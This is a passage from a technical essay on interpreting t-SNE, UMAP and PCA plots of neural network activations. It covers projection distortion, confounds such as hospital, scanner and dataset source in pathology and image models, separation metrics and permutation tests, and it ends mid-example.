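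On the three smallest data sets, Yang and colleagues varied the perplexity from 10 to 150 and tried two better optimisers. The optimisers often found layouts with a lower loss, but the clusters were no clearer. Another projection method, stochastic cluster embedding, did show the clusters, even though its layouts had a higher t-SNE loss. So t-SNE missed the clusters at least partly because of the loss it minimises. However, the tuning was not exhaustive. The smallest data set had 58,000 points, so Kobak and Berens' rule of thumb, 1% of the number of points, would give a perplexity of 580. Yang and colleagues report that larger values merge everything into one clump.

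A different algorithm could avoid some of these failures, but no algorithm can remove the limits of a flat plot. Suppose one document is a neighbour of many others that are not neighbours of one another, as a general encyclopedia article might be. A faithful plot would put all the others within some distance *r* of it and more than *r* from each other, but a plane has room for only five such points.

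Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) turned this into a general result in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*. They treat the data as a graph with links between neighbours, and ask how many dimensions a map needs to keep linked points close and unlinked points apart. For nearly all graphs, that number grows with the logarithm of the number of points, even if the map allows some overlap between the two kinds of distance, so no fixed number of dimensions is enough. The same is typically true of graphs with a built-in cluster structure.

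The strength of this result depends on how accurately the map must preserve the links between neighbours. With its constants worked out, the general bound rules out a two-dimensional plot only at about a million points. An older theorem that Snoeck and colleagues cite is much stricter, but it applies to maps from which every link can be recovered exactly. For such a map, nearly all graphs on *n* points need at least *n*/15 dimensions, or more than 130 for 2,000 documents. Both results concern typical graphs, and a trained network's activations could have a far more orderly neighbour graph. The theorems make some false or missing neighbours very likely in a large plot, but they don't show how many a particular plot contains.

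### Distinctions that take up little variance

Even a plot that shows the main geometry without distortion can omit something the network computes. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports the original experiments behind the easy and hard features mentioned earlier. The network received 32 binary inputs and had two separate outputs, one for each feature. The easy feature was a copy of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even.

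The network learned both features perfectly, but the hard one accounted for so little variance that it did not show in a plot of the first two principal components. When the researchers kept only those two components of the activations, the network still got the easy feature right every time. It did no better than chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four components.

The low-variance direction affected the network's output. Lampinen and colleagues moved the activations along the direction associated with each feature, and could reverse the network's answer on that feature without changing its answer on the other. Reversing the hard feature took a smaller shift, as expected if the network encodes it on a smaller scale. Variance is therefore a poor measure of how much a feature matters to the output.

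t-SNE did somewhat better than PCA on this network, since it depends on neighbours instead of overall variance. But when the researchers trained networks on more easy features, the hard feature became difficult to find in t-SNE plots as well, while the easy ones formed very clear clusters.

Several things determine which features dominate. Networks tend to represent a feature more strongly if they learn it early, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Nonlinear features are also less likely to dominate because a network can compute them in several ways, which spreads their variance over more directions. Features present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Rarity alone explains part of this difference, because if both features shift the activations by the same amount, the rarer one produces only 36% as much variance.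 In transformers trained on simple English sentences, features with many possible values, such as which noun is the subject, dominated the layer before the output. Whether that noun was singular or plural took up much less variance. In a plot of token activations, the identity of the word could similarly hide a two-way distinction between law and medicine.

These tendencies have exceptions. Image networks with residual connections, which let a layer's input skip past it, sometimes represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Some combinations of training settings gave the hard feature a slight advantage. A reader therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that the most visible feature is always the simplest.

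A PCA plot can hide a group of points even when its axes hold nearly all the variance. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a language model with three million parameters. The paper describes each token by 16 numbers, one for each attention head, which measure how the prediction of that token varies as the head's weights vary. In a UMAP plot, one group of tokens stuck out from the rest like a fin. These were spaces that followed other spaces, such as those that indent a line of code, and tokens further out along the fin tended to have more spaces before them. A plot of the first three principal components showed no fin, even though the first two held about 98% of the variance. The information that set these tokens apart seems to lie in the fourth component and beyond, where each component holds less than 0.4% of the variance.

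In principle, a system's internal states can look completely unrelated to what it computes. The 2025 paper by Lampinen and colleagues gives the example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each step turns one encrypted state into another, and decrypting the last one gives the correct answer. A plot of the states would show no recognisable structure, because the encryption is designed to hide it. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, and the paper presents it as an extreme case, not as a description of trained networks. Still, the example shows that a system can use a distinction without displaying it in a simple form.

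### The dispute over cell plots

Biologists have argued about these plots for longer than interpretability researchers have, because they routinely use t-SNE and UMAP to display the gene activity of single cells. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that two-dimensional plots of the same data can support contradictory interpretations, and that a cluster, or a connection between two clusters, may be an arbitrary distortion. They compare the plots to forcing the data into the shape of an elephant. More fundamentally, they object that nobody can specify in advance which properties of the data a plot will preserve, a problem that marking the uncertain cells would not solve.

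In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reply that this conclusion depends on poorly chosen measures. They accept that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances, but when they measured whether cells kept their neighbours and whether cells of the same type stayed together, they found that the plots contain biologically relevant information.

The reply refutes the claim that the plots are arbitrary. When documents from one domain sit together in a t-SNE plot, many of them are usually neighbours in the feature space. The reply is a weaker answer to the complaint that a reader can't tell which parts of a given plot to trust. Lause and colleagues could defend the cell plots because they went back to the high-dimensional data and measured how much of its structure the plots had preserved, which a reader who has only the figure cannot do.

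### How researchers choose their plots

Methods that are sound for some purposes can mislead when used for others. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analytics, the use of interactive graphics to analyse data. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. Researchers often used each method for tasks that the reviewers consider unsuitable, and UMAP had the highest rate of misuse of the four common methods. The pattern was similar in papers published after well-known guides to t-SNE and UMAP, so warnings alone do not seem to have changed much.

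Jeon and colleagues then interviewed twelve researchers who use such plots. Eight said they had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or pleasing to look at, with well-separated clusters. Four adjusted settings without understanding what the settings did. Three chose UMAP partly because they expected reviewers to object to a less familiar method. In separate interviews with eight specialists, five blamed well-maintained software that makes t-SNE and UMAP much easier to run than the alternatives.

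Twelve people are a small sample, and few of them study the internals of neural networks. But adjusting settings until clusters separate would weaken the evidence in any field. If one plot in ten shows a false gap, a researcher who makes twenty independent versions has an 88% chance of getting at least one false gap. The published figure would look the same as one produced on the first attempt. To judge it, a reader needs to know how many versions the researcher made and how this one was chosen.

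### Safeguards

One remedy is to show that a pattern survives changes in the settings. Wang and colleagues made UMAP plots from 260,000 tokens, with values of `n_neighbors` from 15 up to the equivalent of about 8,000, and dismissed any pattern that was not visible in all of them. Varying `min_dist` from 0 to 0.5 made no substantial difference. They also trained the model four times from different random starting weights. All four versions had the fin of spaces, but only two went through a stage in which it was detached from the main body. Finally, without using UMAP, they grouped spaces by how many spaces came before them and averaged the original 16 numbers within each group. The averages changed as the run of spaces grew longer.

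A sweep of this kind catches patterns that depend on one setting, and repeated training catches patterns that appear in only one training run. Neither would detect an impostor like the one Bergam and colleagues built, because their theorem holds at every perplexity. Requiring a pattern to appear at every setting can also discard small groups that are real, because large values of `n_neighbors` blur fine detail.

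Some methods score the reliability of each dot in a plot. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* uses the leave-one-out map to test what happens to a dot when its input changes slightly. A dot that would jump across the plot is scored as unreliable. The method needs no labels. In one test, the researchers plotted features that an image classifier had extracted from a few thousand photographs. Many of the photographs with suspicious scores were hard to classify by eye, although t-SNE had placed them with one cluster or another as if they clearly belonged there. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* presents another tool for finding doubtful points and choosing settings.

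Such scores help identify false gaps, which are the most direct threat to a claim that a model separates two domains. If the dots on the facing edges of the law and medicine clusters are unreliable, the gap between the clusters probably is too. The leave-one-out method assumes that adding one point barely moves the others. The researchers checked this assumption on their own data, but it fails for the point that Bergam and colleagues placed at the mean.

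Sweeps and scores can both miss a distinction that accounts for too little variance to affect the layout. In the experiments with easy and hard features, the researchers found the hard feature because they had trained the network on it and knew to look for it. With an ordinary language model, somebody has to think of the distinction and then test for it directly, for example with a probe.

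## If the clusters are real, are they clusters of meaning?

Clusters in a language model's activations can match domains closely. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, took 2,000 English sentences from each of five collections: EU legislation, European Medicines Agency documents, software manuals and interface text, translations of the Koran, and film and television subtitles. They ran each sentence through a language model, averaged the last layer's activations over the sentence's tokens, and used an algorithm to sort the averages into five clusters without using the collection labels.

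They scored the result by purity, the share of sentences that belong to the most common domain in their cluster. With five equal groups, purity cannot fall below 20%. BERT-base, an early language model, reached 87.7%.

The algorithm clustered activations instead of dots in a plot, and purity was still 85.7% when the researchers skipped an initial PCA step, so projection distortion can't explain the result. Vocabulary explains only part of it, since averaged word2vec vectors, which represent a word by the same numbers in every context and ignore word order, reached 53.7%. BERT's use of context probably accounts for much of the difference, although the gap was smaller with fifteen clusters (88.4% for BERT and 73.4% for word2vec).

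### What the misplaced sentences have in common

Some of BERT's errors suggest that surface traits influenced the clusters. Misplaced sentences averaged 11.6 tokens, against 20.5 for the whole set, presumably because short sentences contain fewer clues. The software cluster included 597 sentences from other domains, 340 of which contained numbers. The subtitle cluster included 372 sentences from other domains, and 61% of these contained a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% of all sentences. One of them, "What is Avonex?", is a question about a drug but was grouped with film dialogue.

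Other errors look like correct readings. A subtitle that mentioned the International Criminal Court fell in the law cluster, and a legal line about viruses fell in the medical one. A few errors are harder to classify, such as the phrase "Automatic Red-Eye Removal", from a photo program, which also fell in the medical cluster. This suggests that a word associated with medicine was enough to place it there.

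Aharoni and Goldberg take the sensible errors as a reason to define domains by the data rather than by the source of a text. These sentences are informative because their content and source suggest different domains. But they were found only because they counted as errors. A legal sentence about viruses that stayed with the other legal sentences would have counted as correct, so the analysis can't show how often content outweighs source. When content and source match, their effects can't be separated, because each domain came from a single collection. The purity of 87.7% therefore measures agreement with the source as much as with the subject.

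Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*, found something similar on a much larger scale when they clustered text from the Pile, a training corpus assembled from many sources. With most models, the clusters were fairly pure by source. They interpret this as agreement with human judgement, or at least with that of the people who assembled the corpus. However, one of the two purest sets of clusters came from averages of a small language model's input vectors, which contain no information about word order or context. Vocabulary alone can therefore be enough to group text largely by source. Vocabulary can differ because of subject matter, as with "plaintiff" and "placebo", but also because of spelling, boilerplate or markup.

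### Tissue images that cluster by hospital

In pathology, researchers have found clear clusters that mostly reflect something other than disease. Pathology foundation models are networks trained on many images of stained tissue, and researchers use their features for tasks such as detecting cancer. Each hospital cuts, stains and scans tissue in its own way, which leaves visible traces unrelated to disease.

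De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, ran ten such models on 2,000 small image patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. They made a t-SNE plot for each model and coloured the dots once by cancer type and once by centre. The dots grouped somewhat by cancer type but usually more clearly by centre, and for a model called Phikon-v2 the separation by centre was almost perfect. A reader who saw only the plots coloured by cancer type would have found some support for clustering by cancer type but missed the usually stronger clustering by centre.

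To compare the two influences without relying on the plots, de Jong and colleagues defined a robustness index. For each patch *i*, take the *k* nearest neighbours in the full feature space, $N_k(i)$, with *k* = 50. Then count how many share its cancer type *y* and how many share its centre *c*, and divide the totals:

$$R_k = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \mathbf{1}(y_j = y_i)}{\sum_i \sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \mathbf{1}(c_j = c_i)}$$

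The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If 30 of a typical patch's neighbours share its cancer type and 40 share its centre, the index is 0.75. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2.

An index of 1 is ambiguous. In this data set, the cancer types and the centres happen to form groups of the same sizes, so randomly chosen neighbours would match on either label about 21% of the time, giving an index of 1. The index would also be 1 if all neighbours shared both the cancer type and the centre. It shows which label neighbours share more often, but not how often they share either one.

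A simple classifier trained on Phikon-v2's features identified the centre a patch came from with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. For Virchow2, the figures were 95.7% and 78.6%. Virchow2 was the only model whose neighbourhoods favoured cancer type, yet its features still contained enough information to identify the centre.

De Jong and colleagues then asked whether the centre causes mistakes. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. When the classifier is wrong, the neighbours with the wrong type are responsible, so the researchers checked which centres those neighbours came from. They limited this analysis to breast and colon cancer, which had patches from all five centres. If centres made no difference, a fifth of the responsible neighbours should have come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2's closest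 neighbours, the share was over 95%. The researchers call responsible neighbours from the patch's own centre same-center confounders. Their effect shows that clustering by centre affects a classifier built on the features, which is a stronger finding than a pattern in a plot.

The five cancer labels also correspond to five different organs, and the researchers selected patches that showed regular tissue. A cluster of "breast cancer" patches may therefore reflect breast tissue rather than cancer.

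### Later work on the same models

PathoROB, a benchmark published in June 2026, extended the analysis to 20 models, 28 tissue classes and 34 centres. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin institute whose researchers helped build it, the hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. One model had learned to associate a hospital with healthy tissue and labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), another pathology benchmark, cites the PathoROB work as finding a correlation of 0.69 between robustness and the size of the training data. More data seems to help, but no model was fully robust.

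In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) clustered Phikon-v2's full activations for lymph-node patches from five Dutch centres. They compared the clusters with two sets of labels, using an index that is near 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones. Agreement was 0.46 with the centre and 0.00 with whether the patch contained a tumour. In a PCA plot, the three centres that had used the same model of scanner merged into one cloud, while the other two each formed their own. The apparent clustering by hospital was therefore at least partly clustering by scanner, which shows that finding one confound doesn't establish which property is responsible.

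Phikon-v2's features contain information about tumours, despite the agreement of 0.00. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) used patches from the same benchmark and recovered tumour status from nearest neighbours in Phikon-v2's feature space with about 95% accuracy. This is compatible with an agreement of 0.00 if tumour and normal patches sit apart inside each hospital's cloud. The clusters followed the distinction that took up the most room in the feature space, much as the easy feature took up the most room in Lampinen and colleagues' small network.

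Filiot and colleagues then fine-tuned Phikon-v2 to be less sensitive to scanners and stains. This left agreement at 0.01 with the centre and 0.67 with tumour status, although none of the five centres was used in the fine-tuning. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports better robustness for every model it fine-tuned. A reader would draw opposite conclusions from the two versions of Phikon-v2 about whether the model represents tumours, even though tumour status was easy to recover from the original.

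### Dataset, format and length

Hospitals are a special case of a general confound, the identity of the dataset. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) revived a 2011 experiment called "Name That Dataset", in which a network predicts which collection an image came from. On three large collections of web images (YFCC, CC and DataComp), a modern network was right 84.7% of the time, against 33% for chance. This accuracy is weak evidence that the collections differ greatly in what they depict, because twenty human experts scored only 45.4%, while a network with just 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

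Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, traced much of this to resolution. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and resizing them to a common size leaves faint traces. The researchers generated 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and networks trained on real photographs assigned 75–83% of them to DataComp. With textures of 640 × 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, the networks assigned about half to CC. The researchers also shrank each photograph, enlarged it again, and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these residues identified the collection 88–89% of the time, slightly better than networks trained on the photographs. The residues still contain some outlines, so this test, unlike the one with textures, does not entirely exclude content.

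Saleknia and Sabokrou recommend clustering without labels as a better measure of differences in content. They clustered features from DINOv2, a general image model, and the clusters matched the collections for 47% of images after a UMAP step and for 40% without it. They also tested the method on pairs of original and artificially sharpened images, which have the same content. A fine-tuned network told the two versions apart with 95% accuracy, and a simple classifier on fixed features did so with 77% accuracy. Clustering was 50% accurate, the same as guessing.

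This supports clustering for DINOv2 and this kind of image, but the rule doesn't hold in general. In pathology, Phikon-v2's clusters also formed without labels, and they grouped images by hospital. Clustering without labels avoids amplifying faint traces, but it can't help when the strongest pattern is a surface trait. Saleknia and Sabokrou acknowledge that their method depends entirely on the quality of the features.

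Some confounds are much cruder. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a network that classified face photographs far more accurately than chance when given only a 20 × 20-pixel corner of each one that did not show the face.

Text has equivalents of all these traces. Format includes headings, citations, line breaks and errors left by converting PDFs. Length affects any plot where each dot is an average over tokens, because averages over more tokens vary less. If tokens varied independently, the averages for 10,000-token court opinions would spread only a tenth as widely as those for 100-token forum posts. Long documents would form a tight clump inside a wide scatter of short ones, even if both were about the same subjects.

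### Plots coloured by the training labels

Some plots show separation because the training procedure required it. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier to distinguish law from medicine, plots the activations of its last hidden layer, and colours the dots by the same two labels. The output layer computes a score for each label from the activation vector *h*, and the classifier answers "law" when

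$$w_{\text{law}} \cdot h + b_{\text{law}} > w_{\text{med}} \cdot h + b_{\text{med}}$$

where the *w* and *b* are learned weights. This inequality divides the feature space along a flat boundary. If the classifier is right about 98% of the documents, then 98% of the activations lie on the correct side. The accuracy figure already says so, and the plot adds nothing to it as evidence that the classifier has learned the distinction.

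Training also tends to separate the groups. The usual loss for one document is log(1 + e^(−*m*)), where *m* is the amount by which the correct score exceeds the wrong one. The answer is already correct at *m* = 1, but the loss there is 0.31, compared with 0.007 at *m* = 5, so training keeps pushing the groups apart after the classifier has every answer right. A large network that memorised meaningless labels, assigned to the training documents by coin toss, would also separate the two groups in its last layer. Plotting documents that the network has not seen would reveal the memorisation, but so would its accuracy on those documents.

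A loss can also act on the features directly. In *See Through the Noise*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate where people are looking. Their method includes a loss that makes the similarity between features match the similarity between gaze labels, so successful training should arrange the features by gaze direction. In a t-SNE plot of 800 images of one person, the ordinary network's features grouped mainly by head position, while those from the new method were arranged by gaze direction. The paper presents this as validation, but the errors on data sets the network was not trained on are better evidence that the method works. In one such test, the average error fell from 8.07 to 6.58 degrees.

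Selecting examples by cluster can have the same effect. Saleknia and Sabokrou looked at images that their clustering had matched to the right collection and wrote descriptions of the themes they saw, such as outdoor scenes for YFCC. Another model then assigned 84–86% of the correctly matched images in each collection to the expected theme. This confirms that the clusters have themes, but it is much weaker evidence about the collections, because the test left out every image that the clustering had misplaced.

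Colouring by domain is more informative when training did not use the domain labels, as in Aharoni and Goldberg's experiment. A plot of a trained classifier can also be informative if it is coloured by a property other than the training labels. For example, colouring the law and medicine classifier's activations by source could show whether court opinions and statutes form separate groups within law.

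### A design that separates domain from source

When each domain has only one source, colouring a plot by domain also colours it by source, and no analysis of the same data can separate the two effects. Adding sources within each domain helps somewhat. If court opinions, statutes and contracts cluster together, formatting specific to court opinions can't be the reason. But all the legal sources might still share a trait that medical sources lack, such as numbered clauses.

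A crossed design removes more of these explanations by taking every domain from every source. For law and medicine, a researcher could use an encyclopedia, a collection of exam questions and an advice forum, each of which covers both subjects. The researcher could then check whether an encyclopedia article on contract law is closer to forum posts about contracts, which share its domain, or to encyclopedia articles on asthma, which share its source. If the forum posts are usually closer, domain affects distance more than source does.

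Pairs that match on both labels, or on neither, cannot help to decide this. De Jong and colleagues' original index included neighbours that matched on both. As Grisi and colleagues explain, the later PathoROB version leaves them out:

$$\text{index} = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

Here *SO* is the number of neighbours from the same biological class but a different centre, and *OS* is the number from a different class but the same centre, both summed over all patches. Scores from the two versions of the index are not comparable, because they can differ widely on the same data. Suppose a document has 50 neighbours, of which 45 match on both domain and source, 2 match only on domain and 3 match only on source. The original index is 47/48, or 0.98, which looks like a near tie between domain and source, while the new index is 2/5, or 0.40.

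The new index has its own pitfalls. The value expected by chance depends on how many domains and sources there are. If *D* domains and *S* sources are equally represented, random neighbours would give (*S* − 1)/(*S* + *D* − 2), which is 0.5 for two domains and two sources but 0.75 for two domains and four sources. Grisi and colleagues also point out that the index ignores any patch whose neighbours all match on both labels or on neither. In the lymph-node data, only 10–46% of patches counted, depending on the model.

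They propose a margin that gives every patch a score. It uses the average distance to the five nearest neighbours of each informative kind:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}$$

A positive margin means that a patch is closer to patches of the same class from other hospitals than to patches of another class from the same hospital. The median was 0.20 for Virchow2 and −0.44 for a model called Hibou-L, although tumour status could be recovered from both with at least 97% accuracy. Even for Virchow2, 13% of patches had a margin of zero or less. As hospital and diagnosis became more correlated in the data used to train classifiers, the models with higher median margins lost less accuracy.

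In crossed data, the combinations of source and domain should be of similar size, because otherwise the two remain correlated. Passages from the same document resemble each other for many reasons, so they should not count as each other's neighbours. Grisi and colleagues exclude patches from the same slide for this reason. Real collections often lack some combinations. De Jong and colleagues, for example, had only 20 of the 25 possible combinations of cancer type and centre.

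Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, used data on the same six types of skin tumour from each of two hospitals. They measured separation by hospital with a silhouette score, which was 0.69 for one model and 0.03 for another. Since they computed the scores on t-SNE coordinates, the exact values depend partly on the projection.

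The next step is to recolour the same dots by every known confound, including source, length, format, date and language, and for images, the scanner and original resolution. If the dots group more clearly by a confound than by domain, that is a serious problem for a claim about meaning. A confound is a less likely explanation if its colours show no grouping, though a plot can miss a pattern that exists in the full feature space.

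### An untrained baseline

Clusters can also be present in the inputs before a network has learned anything. Suppose an untrained network gives each word a random vector of *D* numbers with variance σ², and a researcher averages these vectors over each document. If word *w* makes up a share $f_w$ of one document and $g_w$ of another, the expected squared distance between the two averages is

$$D\sigma^2 \sum_w (f_w - g_w)^2$$

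The distance depends only on how often each document uses each word. Court opinions and medical papers use different words, so they would separate to some degree even in an untrained network. Before crediting training with a cluster, a researcher should show that the trained network separates the domains more clearly than the same architecture with random weights does under the same analysis. Averaged word vectors like Aharoni and Goldberg's are a stricter baseline, since they also contain what training can learn about words out of context.

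Grisi and colleagues also tested a version of DINOv2 trained on natural images instead of tissue. It identified tumour status with 92% accuracy and the hospital with 91%. The 20 pathology models identified tumour status with 93–99% accuracy, so most of the ability to separate tumour from normal tissue in this test did not require training on pathology images. The pathology models were also at least as good as DINOv2 at identifying the hospital. Eleven of them had a lower median margin than DINOv2, which means their neighbourhoods depended more on the hospital.

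None of these checks can detect a confound that nobody has thought of. Calculating Grisi and colleagues' margin requires a label for each confound, and a label such as "hospital" combines the scanner, the stain and the patients. Sources can also differ in real content. De Jong and colleagues note that hospitals treat different groups of patients, so removing every trace of the hospital might remove medical information too. Similarly, legal questions on a forum may concern rent and divorce, while an encyclopedia covers constitutions. Matching narrower topics across sources would reduce this problem. A researcher can also hold back one source, define the clusters using the others, and then check whether the held-back legal and medical texts join the right groups. An unknown confound could produce the same result only if it also varied with domain in that source.

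## How can separation be measured and tested?

Researchers can measure how well the colours separate instead of judging it by eye, but they need to calculate the score from the full feature space. A score calculated from the two plotted coordinates includes any gap that the projection created or widened, as in the impostor data that Bergam and colleagues built.

In *Classes are not Clusters* (2023), Jeon, Kuo and colleagues measure how much a plot distorts the separation between classes. For each pair of classes, they calculate the separation in the original data and in the plot, then take the difference. One of their two measures falls when the plot separates the classes more than the data do, and the other falls when it separates them less. The usual practice of scoring only the plot would give a better score to a plot that exaggerates the separation.

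### Three measures on nine documents

The silhouette score of a point *i* depends on two averages. Let *a* be its average distance to the other points in its own group, and let *b* be its average distance to the points of the nearest other group. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

and the score of the whole data set is the average over all points. It runs from −1 to 1.

kNN purity is the average share of a point's *k* nearest neighbours that carry the same label as the point:

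$$\text{kNN purity} = \frac{1}{nk} \sum_i \sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \mathbf{1}(y_j = y_i)$$

Cluster purity, which Aharoni and Goldberg used, is the share of points that belong to the most common domain in their cluster. With $C_c$ for the clusters and $D_d$ for the set of points from domain *d*, the formula is

$$\text{cluster purity} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_c \max_d |C_c \cap D_d|$$

Sam and colleagues average over clusters instead of points, which gives the same result when all clusters are the same size.

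These measures can disagree sharply. Suppose a network represents each document by a single number. Three contracts have the values 0, 1 and 2, three medical papers have 10, 11 and 12, and three court opinions have 20, 21 and 22. The contracts and court opinions are both labeled "law".

With *k* = 2, every document's neighbours share its label, so kNN purity is 1.00, but the silhouette score is only 0.15. The contract at 0 is on average 13.2 away from the other legal documents but only 11 away from the medical papers, so its score is (11 − 13.2)/13.2, or −0.17. The legal documents average −0.20 and the medical papers 0.87. If the researcher keeps every document in the same position but labels contracts and court opinions as separate groups, the silhouette score rises to 0.86.

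Cluster purity depends on how many clusters the researcher chooses. The k-means algorithm, which groups points around averages, gives a purity of 1.00 with three clusters. With two, it merges the medical papers with one of the legal groups, and purity drops to 0.67.

Silhouette is the better measure for the claim that law forms one compact region, and kNN purity for the claim that similar activations usually come from the same domain.

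### Chance levels and blind spots

None of these scores means much without the value it would have if the labels were random. For silhouette, this is about 0 in large groups, or slightly less with more than two groups, because *b* uses whichever of the other groups happens to be nearest. For kNN purity, it depends on the sizes $n_d$ of the domains:

$$\text{expected kNN purity} = \sum_d \frac{n_d (n_d - 1)}{n(n - 1)}$$

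The purity expected by chance is 0.50 for the nine documents. For a large collection that is 90% law and 10% medicine, it is 0.82, so a purity of 0.85 would be barely better than chance. Averaging within each domain and then across domains lowers the chance level to 0.50. A large *k* can also limit the score. With *k* = 5, a medical paper in the example could not score above 0.40, because the example has only two others.

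Cluster purity cannot fall below the share of the largest domain, which is 0.67 for the nine documents. The two-cluster result was equal to this minimum. Purity also rises with the number of clusters. With two equally common domains, splitting the points into random pairs gives an expected purity of 0.75, and making every point its own cluster gives a purity of 1.

A high score doesn't show a gap between the groups. If 2,000 documents are spaced evenly along a line, with law on the left half and medicine on the right, kNN purity with *k* = 10 is above 0.99, since only documents next to the boundary have mixed neighbours. The silhouette score is 0.63. Yet the boundary between law and medicine is no emptier than the rest of the line. To support a claim of separate groups, a researcher also has to show that few documents lie between them.

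Silhouette has the opposite problem in spaces with many dimensions, where distances tend to be nearly equal. Take two round clouds of points in *D* dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres a distance δ apart. Squared distances average 2*D* within a cloud and 2*D* + δ² between clouds, so the silhouette score is roughly

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2D}{2D + \delta^2}}$$

With δ = 10 and *D* = 7,168, as in the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, the silhouette score is 0.003. But along the line between their centres, the clouds are ten standard deviations apart and almost never overlap. kNN purity would be roughly 0.8 for 2,000 points and *k* = 10, because even a slight difference in distance affects which points are nearest. A silhouette score near zero is therefore weak evidence that a network fails to distinguish two domains.

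### Labels that do not match clusters

Many uses of these scores rely on the assumption that each labelled class should form one cluster. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues object that labels often come from outside the data, for example from human annotators, and need not follow the structure of the feature space. One class can form several clusters, as law does in the nine documents, and several classes can share one cluster. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) gives a real example of a class, labelled "abnormal", that split into two dense regions in a t-SNE plot. The t-SNE split alone could be an artifact, but the class also split along a principal component, and PCA cannot create a gap that isn't in the data.

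In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025), van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich propose a way to find out why expected clusters are missing from a plot. They measure the precision and recall of the neighbour graph that t-SNE or UMAP builds before it places any dots. Precision is the share of a point's link weight that goes to points with the same label. Recall measures how well the graph connects the points that share a label. In the most lenient version, a point's recall is 1 if it can reach every other point in its class through links between same-label points, while the strictest version requires a direct link to each of them.

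With *k* = 2, precision is 1 for all nine documents. Lenient recall is 1 for the medical papers but only 0.4 for the legal documents, because each legal document is linked to two of the other five and no chain of links reaches the remaining three. The split among the legal documents therefore lowers recall but not precision or kNN purity.

Van der Hoorn and colleagues tested the measures on three well-separated clusters of 50 points. At a perplexity of 2, t-SNE broke each cluster into fragments, and precision was perfect but recall was very low. At 68, the plot showed three clean clusters, and precision and both versions of recall were 1. At 149, precision fell to 0.37. In a data set of 735 recordings of human activity, the six activity labels corresponded to only about three clusters in UMAP's graph. One activity was mostly separate, with 97% of its link weight inside its own class. The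 other five mixed in a group of two and a group of three.

The graph can also show that a split in the plot is an artifact. In one UMAP plot of 19,029 nerve-fibre paths in the brain, one class appeared to cut another in two. The divided class had high recall, which meant that it was connected in the graph, and it appeared in one piece in a second run with the same settings.

The researchers also use the labels to choose the perplexity, searching for the value that best balances precision and recall. This is a reasonable way to find out whether any setting could show the expected clusters. But it selects the setting that best fits the labels, so the resulting plot is weaker evidence that the labels matter. A fair comparison would run the same search with random labels.

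### Permutation tests

In a permutation test, the researcher calculates the separation score with the true labels, then shuffles the labels among the points many times, keeping the activations fixed, and recalculates the score after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of all labellings, including the true one, that score at least as high as the true labels.

For the nine documents, there are 84 ways to choose which three are medical. Three of these give a kNN purity of 1.00, because the medical label falls on a complete group of three neighbours, so the p-value is 3/84, or 0.036. For the silhouette score, at least seven of the 84 labellings reach 0.15, so the p-value is at least 0.08. Calculating both and reporting only the purity would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

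The researcher should choose the score before seeing the data. If the analysis includes a search, such as trying every layer and reporting the best, the program must repeat the whole search after each shuffle. It is also circular to find two clusters by eye and then confirm them by testing whether they differ. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) single out this mistake in *Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics*, since anyone who divides points into two groups because they look different will find that they differ.

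Shuffling labels is valid only if the shuffled items would be interchangeable when the label had no effect. Suppose the nine points are tokens instead of documents, three each from a contract, a medical paper and a court opinion. Tokens from one document are not independent, so the researcher must shuffle labels among whole documents. There are only three ways to choose the medical document, and kNN purity is 1.00 in all of them. The p-value is now 1, although the points and the score are the same.

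Buja and colleagues follow this rule in an example that asks whether wages develop differently by race. Their data contain between one and 13 measurements per person. They shuffle the race labels among people and keep each person's measurements together.

### Six datasets, fifteen pairings

The same problem arises with datasets. Suppose a researcher has two datasets for each of three domains: court opinions and contracts for law, research papers and patient leaflets for medicine, and company reports and market news for finance. The researcher plots 1,000 tokens from each.

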